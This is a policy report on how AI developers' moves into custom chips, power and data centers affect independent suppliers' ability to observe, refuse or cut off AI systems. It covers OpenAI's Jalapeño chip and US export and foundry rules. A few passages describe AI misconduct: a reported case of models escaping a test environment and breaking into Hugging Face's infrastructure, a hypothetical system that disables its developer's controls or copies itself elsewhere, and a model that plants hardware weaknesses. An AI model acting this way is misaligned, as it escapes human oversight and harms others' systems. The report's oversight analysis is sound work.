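# AI developers' moves into chips, energy and robotics, and what they mean for external oversight

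## The physical inputs of AI and the outsiders who supply them

Modern AI systems depend on a physical stack of chips, data centers, electricity, and the machines and people that build and maintain them. Its heaviest users are the developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and a few others). Developers used to get most of these inputs from outside firms, but several now design their own chips, contract for or buy power plants, and invest in robots. Economists call this vertical integration, in which one company takes over successive stages of its supply chain through ownership, joint design or exclusive contract.

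An outside supplier may be able to notice what an AI developer does, refuse to supply it, or cut it off. When a developer supplies itself, no independent supplier is in a position to do so. How much people outside the company lose depends on whether suppliers could ever have used that position against an AI system that was doing harm.

### From the model to the power plant

A trained model is a very large file of numbers that does nothing until computers run it. Training and running a model both take compute, or computing power, which engineers measure as a rate (operations per second) or a total (operations). Compute comes from data centers, and a compute provider is an entity that owns or operates them and makes their capacity available. Developers without their own data centers usually get compute from one of three cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft or Google. All three also train models,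 so they compete with some of the developers they supply.

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Nvidia sells the best-known kind, the GPU, on the open market, and Google designs its own, the TPU. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), accelerators are the most expensive item in an AI data center, and Broadcom co-designs proprietary ones with large operators such as Google.

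Nvidia leaves the manufacturing to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. The foundry needs machines that print circuits with extreme-ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor, comes from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one working unit.

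Electricity usually comes from a utility over the public grid. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that data centers used 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023 and that projections for 2028 range from 6.7 to 12 percent. Grid connections are the scarce input. A typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for interconnection, the process of study, approval and construction that links it to the grid.

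The last input is labor. Accelerators fail and pumps and fans wear out, so technicians, electricians and cooling engineers have to go on site to replace them. Many of these workers are employed by contractors or equipment makers.

Akimitsu scores the layers on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which antitrust authorities use to measure market concentration. The index is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, multiplied by 10,000, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. US agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. TSMC's 90 percent share of advanced packaging alone adds 0.9² × 10,000 = 8,100 to that layer's score. The figures below are Akimitsu's, as of July 2026.

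| Layer | Usual outside supplier | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud compute | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| Accelerators | Nvidia | 86% | no figure |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC | 92% (all of Taiwan) | no figure |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML | 100% | about 10,000 |

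The models themselves score about 1,150 by usage. Developers, in other words, compete in the crowded part of the stack and draw on suppliers with few rivals or none. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, reached a similar ordering by another route. They used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, then ranked organizations by how far upstream they sit in the network of who supplies whom. TSMC came out on top. US federal agencies and the US military landed near the bottom, because in this network they figure mostly as customers. (The ranking leaves out regulatory ties, so it measures what agencies buy and not what they can order.)

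### Seeing, refusing and stopping

A checkpoint is a point where a party independent of the developer can see an activity, refuse to supply it, or stop it. A party often has only some of these powers. An accountant auditing a shop can see that money is missing but can't stop anyone from taking more. A pharmacist can refuse to fill a forged prescription but can't take back pills the customer already has. A gas company can stop the flow of gas to a leaking house by closing the valve.

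*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains why compute lends itself to such control. Large-scale training often needs thousands of chips in one place and a great deal of electricity, so it is hard to hide. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can withhold them much more easily than data or a copied model. Compute is also easy to count, and few firms make the chips. The paper argues that these properties let governments see who develops and uses advanced AI, influence who builds which systems and when, and enforce their rules. The political scientists Farrell and Newman, whom Akimitsu cites, had earlier described two related powers in global economic networks. A state with jurisdiction over a central node can gather information from what flows through it (the "panopticon effect") and deny adversaries access to it (the "chokepoint effect").

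Whether a supplier can stop a system that is already running depends on what the supplier sells. Chips keep working after they are delivered, even if the seller objects, unless the maker has built in a remote lock. Cloud compute and grid electricity must be supplied continuously, so the provider can cut them off. Maintenance falls in between, because a data center whose technicians stop working will keep running at first but lose capacity as parts fail.

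A supplier of a small, irreplaceable part has little influence by raising its price but a great deal by refusing to sell. Akimitsu relies on a standard result in cost theory, that the percentage rise in a product's cost equals the percentage rise in an input's price multiplied by that input's share of the cost. If the share is 1 percent, a 10 percent price rise adds about 0.1 percent to the product's cost. Gallium, a metal that some chips need and of which China produces about 99 percent, has a negligible share, so even a steep price rise barely affects the chip's buyer. Without gallium, though, nobody can make those chips at any price. Because refusal is all-or-nothing, it is a clumsy way to object to one customer's safety practices.

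### Dependence and oversight

Even a supplier that a developer cannot work without can oversee the developer only if it knows what the developer is doing, has a duty or some other reason to act, and can act in time. For example, every leading-edge accelerator depends on ASML's machines, but ASML sells them to foundries, several transactions away from any model, and learns nothing from the sale about what a developer will train.

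Legal scholars have studied this problem as gatekeeping. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) analyzed liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. These parties can already refuse, and liability adds a reason to do so.

A firm's leverage over a company it polices also depends on which of them pays the other, as *The New Gatekeepers*, a law review article on firms that regulators conscript to police others, illustrates. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook to hire an outside auditor to certify its compliance with the agency's order. The auditor's main sanction was to refuse to sign, and Facebook could respond by hiring another auditor. An oil company that must audit the operators of offshore platforms has more leverage, because it is their customer, or at least a partner they can't easily lose. Most suppliers in the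 physical stack are in the auditor's position, since the developer pays them, but scarcity can offset this. A developer that dislikes one cloud company's questions can move to another, given time, but would struggle to replace TSMC.

Some suppliers know a lot about their customers. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* recounts a January 2025 report by Commission staff, which said that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers give the cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information that others lack. The staff raised this as a competition concern. Knowledge that a firm gathers for commercial reasons might also be useful for safety, but it may not include what a model is doing at a given moment, and the firm may have no duty to share it with anyone.

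Acting in time may be the hardest condition to meet. In July 2026, according to news reports that Cen and colleagues collected, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and used a previously unknown software flaw to break into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is an example of unsafe autonomous operation, in which an AI system acts without effective human direction in ways that cause or threaten serious harm, whether or not its developer wants it stopped. Such an intrusion need not change a chip order or an electricity bill.

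### How far integration goes, and why

The loosest form of integration is a long-term contract, in which the supplier stays independent but commits capacity years ahead. According to a Bloomberg count cited in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026), Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to data centers, leases and energy by late October 2026. A closer tie is joint design, where a developer and a chip company design a product together, as Google and Broadcom do. Exclusive supply goes further and binds one or both sides to a single partner. With ownership, the developer runs that stage of the supply chain itself.

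Some of these ties weaken a supplier's powers more than others. A long-term contract may let the supplier see as much of its customer as before but make refusing to supply a breach, unless the contract allows it. A supplier that helps design a product probably knows more about it than an ordinary seller would. Exclusivity makes a provider's refusal more damaging if the developer is permitted no other provider, but a provider with only one customer would lose all its sales by refusing. Only ownership removes the outsider altogether. Shareholdings make a supplier's independence less clear, and suppliers and customers can each hold shares in the other. In 2012, for example, ASML's three largest customers bought 23 percent of the company to help finance its extreme-ultraviolet machines.

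That example comes from *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024), an early map of these ties as they stood in May 2024. It covers 25 companies, all 300 pairs among them, and five markets: lithography, fabrication, chip design, cloud and AI models. It leaves out companies based mainly in China. Nine of the 25 companies were active in more than one market. Only Alphabet was at the frontier of three (chip design, cloud and models), while OpenAI and Anthropic appeared only in models. Aguirre found that developers and cloud companies were linked mostly by "quasi-integration", meaning partnerships with exclusive terms or minority stakes. Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 was the main outright acquisition. OpenAI then had no data centers and a single cloud provider, Microsoft. By April 2026, press reports collected by Cen and colleagues described that partnership as no longer exclusive.

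The chip industry has gone through the same cycle over a longer period. Early giants such as IBM and Texas Instruments handled machinery, design and fabrication themselves. After TSMC was founded in 1987, more and more companies designed chips without owning a factory. Aguirre saw a swing back toward integration, driven partly by the big technology companies.

Developers have commercial reasons to supply their own physical inputs. One is scarce capacity. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2026 that "we still have demand that exceeds supply", and attributed lower than expected capital spending partly to late deliveries of capacity from third parties, as Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Another is the supplier's margin, which they would no longer have to pay. The economist Joseph Spengler showed in 1950 that a chain of monopolies,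 each adding its own markup, sells less at a higher price than one integrated firm would. In the textbook case of two monopolies and linear demand, the chain sells half as much.

Performance per watt matters because a site's grid connection caps its power, so a more efficient chip yields more compute from the same building. Speed is also a motive, because new power plants face a five-year queue. Aguirre adds that companies want secrecy, mainly from rivals. Companies often hide the same things from regulators. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which includes xAI) together expect to make up to $828 billion in capital investments in 2026.

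### When an outside check would matter

Suppose a developer wants to halt its system and can. It uses its own controls, and a supplier adds at most a backup.

A developer that wants to halt a system but has lost control of it, perhaps because the system has disabled the developer's controls or copied itself onto other machines, would welcome a supplier's help. The supplier would not need a legal duty to act, as long as it could physically cut off the right machines and someone told it which ones they were. A developer that supplies its own power might be able to shut the system down faster, since it would not need anyone's permission to cut the power. But every switch might then be on a company network that the system has already compromised.

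The hardest case is when outsiders think a developer should stop and the developer does not want to. A supplier would then have to act against a paying customer, largely on evidence the customer controls, and would probably want the backing of a law or court order.

A developer's move into chips, energy and robotics arguably removes independent checks on unsafe AI, because a party that can refuse without the developer's consent has value even if it has never refused. Each layer that a developer brings in-house removes one such party, along with the records it keeps and a firm on which a legislature could later have placed a duty. Aguirre notes that integrated companies can closely control information about how many accelerators they have and how large their training runs are, and that outsiders know less about Google's TPUs than about Nvidia's GPUs. Research on taxation gives the argument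 some support, since vertically integrated firms seem better able to dodge taxes, but Aguirre considers the effect less well established for disclosure rules.

One argument that the public loses little from integration is that these suppliers never restrained unsafe AI. They sold chips, floor space and electricity, mostly without any duty to ask how AI developers used them, and few could have told a dangerous system from a harmless one. Suppliers that could cut off a customer had reason to do so over unpaid bills, but little reason to over a model's behavior. Integration may even help. Aguirre allows that an integrated company could comply more readily with strict security rules, and that a concentrated supply chain could adopt monitors and shutdown mechanisms in its chips more quickly.

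## Custom chips: what developers now design and what they still buy

A custom chip is an accelerator that a developer designs, alone or with a partner, for its own use rather than for sale. Google began work on its TPU in 2013, OpenAI unveiled its first chip in June 2026, and Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it is building a team to design one. None of the three owns a chip factory, although people often say that such companies make their own chips. They do the early part of the work and pay other firms for the rest.

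OpenAI's chip, Jalapeño, illustrates the division between what developers design and what they still buy. It is an inference chip, which runs trained models to answer queries but does not train new ones.

### From architecture to rack

Chip design starts with the architecture, the plan for what calculating units a chip has, how much memory it can reach and how data moves between them. OpenAI designed its architecture from scratch. Answering a query has two phases with different bottlenecks. In the first, prefill, the system processes the whole prompt, and its speed is limited by how fast the chip does arithmetic. In the second, decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its speed is limited by how fast the chip can fetch numbers from memory. Nvidia and AMD chips perform much better when an operator assigns the two phases to separate groups of chips,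 according to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026). OpenAI chose a single pool of identical chips because the balance between long prompts and long answers shifts during the day, and chips in the wrong group would sit idle. Because it runs ChatGPT, OpenAI knows that balance better than any chip seller does, which is perhaps the best technical reason for a developer to design its own architecture.

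The next step is logic design, in which engineers describe in code what every circuit does and verify that the design will work as expected. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) outlines the usual verification methods. Engineers first simulate the chip, then load the design onto an FPGA, a chip that can imitate other chips. Formal verification checks the design against every combination of operating conditions. OpenAI did the core design of Jalapeño and Broadcom contributed specific knowledge, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026).

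Physical design turns the logic into a layout of transistors and wires that a factory can print. The layout has to fit the available area, deliver signals on time and keep heat within limits. In its June announcement, OpenAI (2026) credited Broadcom with "silicon implementation", which covers this stage, and with the chip's networking technology. Broadcom has long done such work on Google's TPU. *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Google extended that collaboration to 2031.

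OpenAI says that Jalapeño took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, the point at which the designer sends the final design to the foundry, and that its own models sped up parts of the work. Shan and colleagues date the tape-out to November 2025, about 16 months after the first team members were hired in mid-2024, which they call extremely fast. Both figures can be correct if OpenAI counted from around February 2025 and left out recruitment and early planning.

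After tape-out, other companies do almost all the work. OpenAI said in June that TSMC fabricates Jalapeño. TSMC makes the main processor on the same 3-nanometer process that Nvidia uses for its newest GPU, Rubin. The processor is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

The processor needs high-bandwidth memory beside it, and Jalapeño uses the newest generation, HBM4. Samsung is probably the supplier, although this rests on press reports and analysts' judgment. Reuters' *Samsung to Supply HBM4 Chips for OpenAI's Custom Processor Project* (2026) relays a Korean newspaper's report that Samsung planned to deliver up to 800 million gigabits (100 million gigabytes) in the second half of 2026. To join the memory and processor, Jalapeño uses a TSMC packaging method called CoWoS, which mounts them side by side on a thin layer of wiring.

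Manufacturers normally test chips on the wafer and again after packaging. Few chips this large come out perfect, so OpenAI built in redundancy that lets it use a chip even if some cores or memory channels are defective. Its engineers also had to get the first samples running real software, a stage called bring-up. By late August 2026, nine months after tape-out, they had spent about three months on bring-up, which implies the first chips took roughly six months to arrive.

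Celestica, a Canadian electronics manufacturer, works with OpenAI on boards, racks and complete systems. One rack holds 128 Jalapeño chips in 16 trays. A neighboring rack holds the ordinary AMD processors that manage them, and Broadcom switches carry data between the chips. The two racks together draw about 160 kilowatts.

### Jalapeño's results and rollout

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the chip with Nvidia's Blackwell systems on three openly available models. Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak output, and Blackwell's end-to-end delay was 1.7 to 3.6 times as long. Shan and colleagues, who watched test runs in OpenAI's lab, think Nvidia's Rubin is the fairer comparison, because Rubin systems were already starting to ship while Jalapeño existed only as engineering samples. Jalapeño still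 produced more output per unit of power than Rubin, and about the same output per dollar. The tests used single exchanges of fixed length, which are easier to tune for than agents' long, many-step tasks.

These results make Jalapeño a plausible substitute for Nvidia's chips in inference, but do little to make it one in training. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) points out that OpenAI remains highly dependent on Nvidia and others for training. OpenAI says it will keep deploying Nvidia's and other partners' accelerators widely, for inference as well as training.

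OpenAI is moving inference, the running of finished models, onto its own hardware first. This matters for oversight because a deployed system that acts without effective human direction does so during inference. Training, which produces new and possibly more dangerous models, still needs chips from outside sellers. But inference chips could do part of that work, because much of modern training consists of having a model attempt tasks and grading the attempts, and these chips could generate the attempts.

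The planned scale is very large. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) and Broadcom announced 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed accelerators, with racks going in from the second half of 2026 to the end of 2029. At 160 kilowatts for every 128 chips, each chip accounts for 1.25 kilowatts, so 10 gigawatts would take about 8 million chips of the present kind. (Later generations will probably draw different amounts of power, and cooling would use some of the total.)

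The near-term plan is far smaller. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would begin deployment by the end of the year, but as of early December it seems not to have announced that it has begun. Shan and colleagues expect production to rise gradually through 2027, with most of the output near the end of that year. They give the next goal as 100 megawatts, or about 80,000 chips by the same arithmetic.

OpenAI will not house all of these chips itself. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, named Microsoft as one of the data center partners, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil Jalapeño, a custom chip built for LLM inference* reports that Microsoft is expected to buy 40 percent of the chips. OpenAI could therefore design a chip but run its models on it in a data center that another company controls.

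It is not yet clear whether Samsung will manufacture a later generation of OpenAI's chips. In September 2026, Harrison Kim, the head of OpenAI Korea, told reporters in Seoul that the two companies had made progress on "joint production and research" for OpenAI's next chips. A day later, OpenAI Korea said that Kim had been referring to the existing relationship and that it had "nothing new to announce", according to KSL's *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation*. That relationship includes a 2025 letter of intent for Samsung to supply memory for OpenAI's Stargate data centers. TrendForce's *OpenAI Says It Is Working with Samsung on Next-Gen Chips* (2026) relays a Korean outlet's warning that it was too early to infer a manufacturing order.

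### Anthropic's program

Anthropic is at a much earlier stage. In April 2026, people familiar with its plans told Reuters that it had no specific design or dedicated team and might still decide only to buy chips, as NDTV reported. Liu later reported in *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*, citing three people with direct knowledge of the project, that early work had begun and that Anthropic had held talks with Samsung about manufacturing.

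On August 5 Anthropic confirmed that it was building an in-house chip design team. It said it would design chips and models together so that its model, Claude, runs faster and more efficiently. The Standard's *Anthropic to build in-house chip design team for Claude, hire engineers* reports that the company called custom chips the latest step in a multi-chip strategy. The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude* reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Nvidia and AMD all remain part of that strategy.

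The manufacturer remains unconfirmed, unlike the team and its purpose. In September TrendForce, again citing press reports, said the Samsung talks were exploring Samsung's 2-nanometer process and its packaging. The talks had not yet reached detailed design, testing or manufacture. SiliconANGLE wrote that the chip will probably be for inference, like Jalapeño. That is a reasonable guess, because running models is often an AI company's largest infrastructure expense.

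If Anthropic chose Samsung, it might have fewer outside suppliers than OpenAI. Samsung fabricates chips, packages them and makes high-bandwidth memory, so it could in principle handle all three steps. Anthropic would then face less competition for TSMC's capacity, but if Samsung refused to supply it, all three steps would stop.

If Anthropic matched OpenAI's 16 months from first hires to tape-out, counting from August 2026, it would tape out its first chip around December 2027 and receive samples in mid-2028. Until it has its own chips, it will have to run Claude on other companies' chips, including those designed by its competitors Google and Amazon.

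### Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta

The large technology companies started years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers* dates Amazon's first AI chip, Inferentia, to 2018 and the start of Microsoft's Maia program to about 2019. The owner leads the design of each chip below.

| Chip | Owner | In use in early 2026 | Design partner | Foundry | Can outsiders use it? |
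|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU | Google | Ironwood | Broadcom | TSMC | Yes, by renting from Google Cloud |
| Trainium | Amazon | Trainium3 | Alchip (reported) | TSMC | Yes, by renting from AWS |
| Maia | Microsoft | Maia 200 | Global Unichip (reported) | TSMC | Mostly through Microsoft's own services |
| MTIA | Meta | MTIA 2 | Broadcom | TSMC | No |

Google and Amazon have benefited most from their chip programs. Their chips can train models as well as run them, so both companies can rely less on Nvidia than OpenAI currently can. Amazon says that Trainium costs 30 to 40 percent less than equivalent Nvidia hardware for some workloads.

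Few figures exist for how much of each owner's compute comes from its own chips. Shan and colleagues write that Microsoft's and Meta's programs have made little progress despite many years of work, which suggests the share is small at those two companies. The two companies' experience also shows that money and a large internal market don't guarantee a competitive chip, so a developer that announces a chip program may keep buying from Nvidia for a long time.

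### Why a new chip can deepen old dependencies

Jalapeño reduces the number of accelerators OpenAI has to buy from Nvidia, but not the number of companies OpenAI depends on. Broadcom now has roughly the role Nvidia had as the intermediary between the developer and the factory. Shan and colleagues attribute part of Jalapeño's cost advantage to this swap, because Broadcom's margins are high but lower than Nvidia's. Broadcom also knows how many chips OpenAI orders, much as Nvidia would have known from a sale, so OpenAI's move into chips has so far changed which outsiders know about its hardware without removing them.

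Developers that design their own chips depend more directly on factories. When a developer buys a GPU, Nvidia has already reserved the wafers, memory and packaging. A developer with its own design has to secure them too, usually through its design partner, and competes with Nvidia for them. TrendForce notes that Jalapeño needs the same kinds of advanced wafers, memory and packaging capacity as Nvidia's current chips, and that Nvidia already holds a substantial part of the HBM4 supply. With millions of chips planned, OpenAI would be directly exposed to a shortage at a memory maker.

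Changing foundries is also hard. Each foundry has its own rules for how engineers may lay out transistors and wires, so a company that moves a chip from TSMC to Samsung has to redo much of the physical design and verify it again. A buyer of finished accelerators can switch from Nvidia to AMD without any chip design work, although it has to adapt its software.

Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel offer manufacturing at or near the leading edge to outside customers. All three use ASML's machines, so switching foundries would not end a developer's dependence on ASML. The three large memory makers and TSMC's packaging lines are also as hard to replace as before.

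Developers that start designing chips take on a less visible dependency on design software, which companies that only buy GPUs don't need. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens supply most of the programs that turn a chip's logic into a layout and check the result. Chip designers usually license these programs for a fixed period, so a vendor could decline to renew. That would disrupt the next design, but finished chips would keep running.

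While these dependencies grow, a developer may come to depend less on any one seller of accelerators. Nvidia's position rests partly on CUDA, the software that programmers use to run calculations on its GPUs, because moving a model to another chip means rewriting many small, highly tuned programs. OpenAI reports that its team used its Codex coding agent to bring three models that were not in Jalapeño's original plan to high performance within two months. If AI can do this rewriting cheaply, a developer can switch accelerators more easily and would be harmed less if Nvidia refused to supply it. It would still depend on TSMC as much as before, since TSMC fabricates nearly all of the alternatives.

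### What AI-assisted design can speed up

OpenAI says its models helped design Jalapeño by exploring possible implementations, shortening the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying, and improving the arithmetic circuits. According to OpenAI figures cited by Shan and colleagues, this saved 10 percent of the space in the units that multiply grids of numbers and 8 percent in another set of calculating units. Smaller circuits leave room for more of them on the same piece of silicon. After the chip existed, AI also wrote software for it, which ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than human experts' code for selected parts of one model.

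OpenAI attributes the speed of the nine-month schedule to close work between its hardware and software engineers, Broadcom's expertise, and the use of its models. Nobody ran the same project without the models, so how much each factor contributed is unknown.

Anthropic wants to use AI to verify chip designs. According to SiliconANGLE, one of its job listings describes simulations in which Claude would learn to test new designs, with an emphasis on formal methods. These methods suit AI well because a computer can check a proof about a circuit regardless of who or what produced it. But a formal check compares a design with a written specification, so it can't catch a mistake in the specification itself. If one model wrote the specification, the design and the tests, the same error might run through all three. A badly misaligned model could in theory deliberately leave a weakness in hardware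 that its successors would run on, which is a good reason to keep human engineers or an independent tool in the process.

Better design tools could let a small team design a chip that once required a large team. More developers might then design chips, and those that already do might rely less on a partner such as Broadcom. Fewer outsiders would then know a chip well, even if the number of factories stayed the same.

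AI does much less to shorten the factory's part. The Jalapeño project takes about 34 months, from February 2025, when design apparently began, to the end of 2027, when most of the chips should come out. Even if AI had eliminated the nine months of design before tape-out, OpenAI would still have faced another 25 months of fabrication, testing, revision and rising production. AI can shorten some of that too, especially the software work and the revisions. OpenAI's second version of the chip, already in TSMC's factory in August 2026, improves performance per watt by about 25 percent. But each revision has to go through the factory again, and extra capacity requires buildings, lithography machines and trained staff. Elon Musk's companies plan to make chips themselves in a factory called Terafab, which would still need machines from ASML to make leading-edge chips.

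## What chip sellers, foundries and export authorities can check

Outsiders get most of their chances to check a chip when it changes hands. A foundry has to accept the design, a seller has to accept the buyer, and a government has to license some exports.

A foundry that receives a design learns the chip's size, the manufacturing process and the number of wafers the customer wants, and it can decline the order before making any chips. A seller's records show who bought its accelerators, how many they bought and where it shipped them. When an export requires a license, a government agency examines the buyer and can attach conditions. In the United States that agency is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. In a January rule on certain exports to China, BIS (2026) required that the chips be independently tested in the United States and that the recipient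 have adequate security.

A developer that designs chips for its own US data centers stops buying finished accelerators, so it no longer depends on a seller that keeps records and can refuse to supply it. Export authorities lose no check, because the developer never needed a license for a domestic site. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) makes clear that the license requirement applies to destinations outside the United States. The foundry still has to accept the design, and it may learn more than before about who will use the chips. TSMC knows that the Jalapeño chips it makes are for OpenAI and its partners, whereas it usually can't tell which of Nvidia's customers will run a GPU it makes for Nvidia.

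| Event | Who can check | Nvidia GPU for a US data center | Developer's own chip for a US data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design acceptance | Foundry | Yes, with Nvidia as the customer | Yes, with the developer or its design partner as the customer |
| Sale of finished accelerators | Chip seller | Yes | No |
| Export license | BIS | No | No |

Licenses matter more for data centers abroad, but the US government has begun to exempt US AI companies there too. A July rule in the Federal Register (2026) keeps the license requirement for advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates but exempts certain buyers, including a list of AI companies headquartered in the US.

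### What Nvidia knew about its buyers

When an AI developer makes its own chips instead of buying them, the loss to the public depends on what the seller would have learned from the sale. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that a global team at the company evaluates potential sales, conducts due diligence and looks for red flags (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). All of this work concerns export compliance.

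The case of one customer, Megaspeed, shows how far Nvidia's checks reached. Huang testified that he learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at its data centers. Nvidia put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang had long denied that anyone was smuggling Nvidia's advanced chips into China, and first conceded it at the hearing. He also said that Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates from media reports. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

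A chip seller did refuse a customer, which most suppliers in the physical stack cannot show they have done. But the refusal came at least five months after Huang learned of the government's investigation, and it could not bring back chips already delivered. The suspicion was also about where the chips were, not what they were used to compute.

The buyer in Nvidia's records may also be a company that never runs a model, because many chips reach users through server makers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that in March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of one such company, Super Micro, for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Nvidia probably knows far more about its largest customers, whose engineers work with Nvidia's to tune software. Nothing in Huang's testimony suggests that Nvidia uses this knowledge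 to judge whether their models are safe.

### The foundry due-diligence rule

A government can cover many chip designers at once by placing a duty on the few foundries they all use. The US Bureau of Industry and Security did this in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. It contains a know-your-customer rule, which requires a supplier to verify who its customers are and keep records of them. US export law reaches TSMC's factories in Taiwan because they use American technology.

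Under the rule, a foundry must presume that any processor made on a 16/14-nanometer or more advanced process is a controlled data-center chip. BIS based the presumption on the process because a foundry always knows which one it is using. By contrast, foundries struggle to work out a chip's performance from its design file, and their contracts may forbid them to analyze the file.

A foundry can overcome the presumption by showing that the finished package has too few transistors to be an advanced AI chip. The foundry, or a packaging company that BIS has approved, must attest that the count is below 30 billion. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. BIS defines the count for each piece of silicon as the transistor density of the process multiplied by the area. At an illustrative density of 200 million per square millimeter,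 a processor of 800 square millimeters has 160 billion transistors, more than five times the 30 billion limit, so a chip as large as Jalapeño can't qualify this way.

A chip can qualify through its designer. BIS published a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Tesla. The original list did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Jalapeño may qualify because Broadcom is on the list, depending on which company BIS regards as the designer. Companies not on the list can temporarily qualify as "authorized" designers if they are headquartered in Taiwan or certain other countries, have no parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, and agree to give the foundry information that the foundry passes to BIS.

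For authorized designers, the foundry files a quarterly report with product names, quantities and a vetting form. The form, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in *Reporting requirements for "front-end fabricators"*, has 21 questions, including whether the customer lacks a website, has an address matching one on a US screening list, or has refused to answer questions about end users. The foundry does not have to file these reports for approved designers, which BIS has already vetted. The government therefore gets a regular count of chips made for lesser-known firms but not of those made for Alphabet or Amazon.

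The rule remains in force. Authorized status was due to become temporary on April 13, 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31. After that, a designer will keep the status for only 180 days after it applies for approval. The presumption now has less effect. BIS wrote it to work with a worldwide license requirement from another January 2025 rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, but announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule's new requirements. BIS still enforces the older license requirement for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever outside the United States those companies operate.

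### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

BIS issued the foundry rule a few months after the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an AI accelerator made by the Chinese technology company Huawei and found a TSMC processor inside. US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. Two people told Reuters, according to TechSpot, that Huawei had given its design to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and that Sophgo had placed the order with TSMC. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

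TSMC reportedly made nearly 3 million of these chips (TelecomLead, *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei*). A foundry cannot tell from a design who developed it or who will use it (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*). But TSMC could see that the chip had tens of billions of transistors, which made it expensive to develop, and that the order came from a little-known company affiliated with a designer of bitcoin-mining hardware. Given both facts, TSMC should probably have questioned the order.

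After the discovery, TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and informed the US and Taiwanese governments, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*. On November 11, 2024, the United States ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips made on 7-nanometer or more advanced processes to China, according to PhoneArena. The United States then blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025. In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC might be fined more than $1 billion, in an article reprinted by Claims Journal as *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). The Commerce Department does not seem to have announced a penalty since.

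TSMC also became more careful, and in 2025 it ended its relationship with PowerAIR, a Singapore customer, after an internal investigation. However, Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights still found TSMC processors in several samples of Huawei's next accelerator. The processors may have come from stock that TSMC made before the cutoff.

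The case shows that a foundry can stop an order within days of learning about a problem, but may need someone else to find it. The case has limited relevance to AI developers, however. TSMC failed to identify the real customer, whereas there is no doubt who is behind a chip from Google or OpenAI. TechInsights could examine Huawei's accelerator because it could obtain one, but a custom chip that never leaves its designer's data centers is much less likely to reach an independent laboratory.

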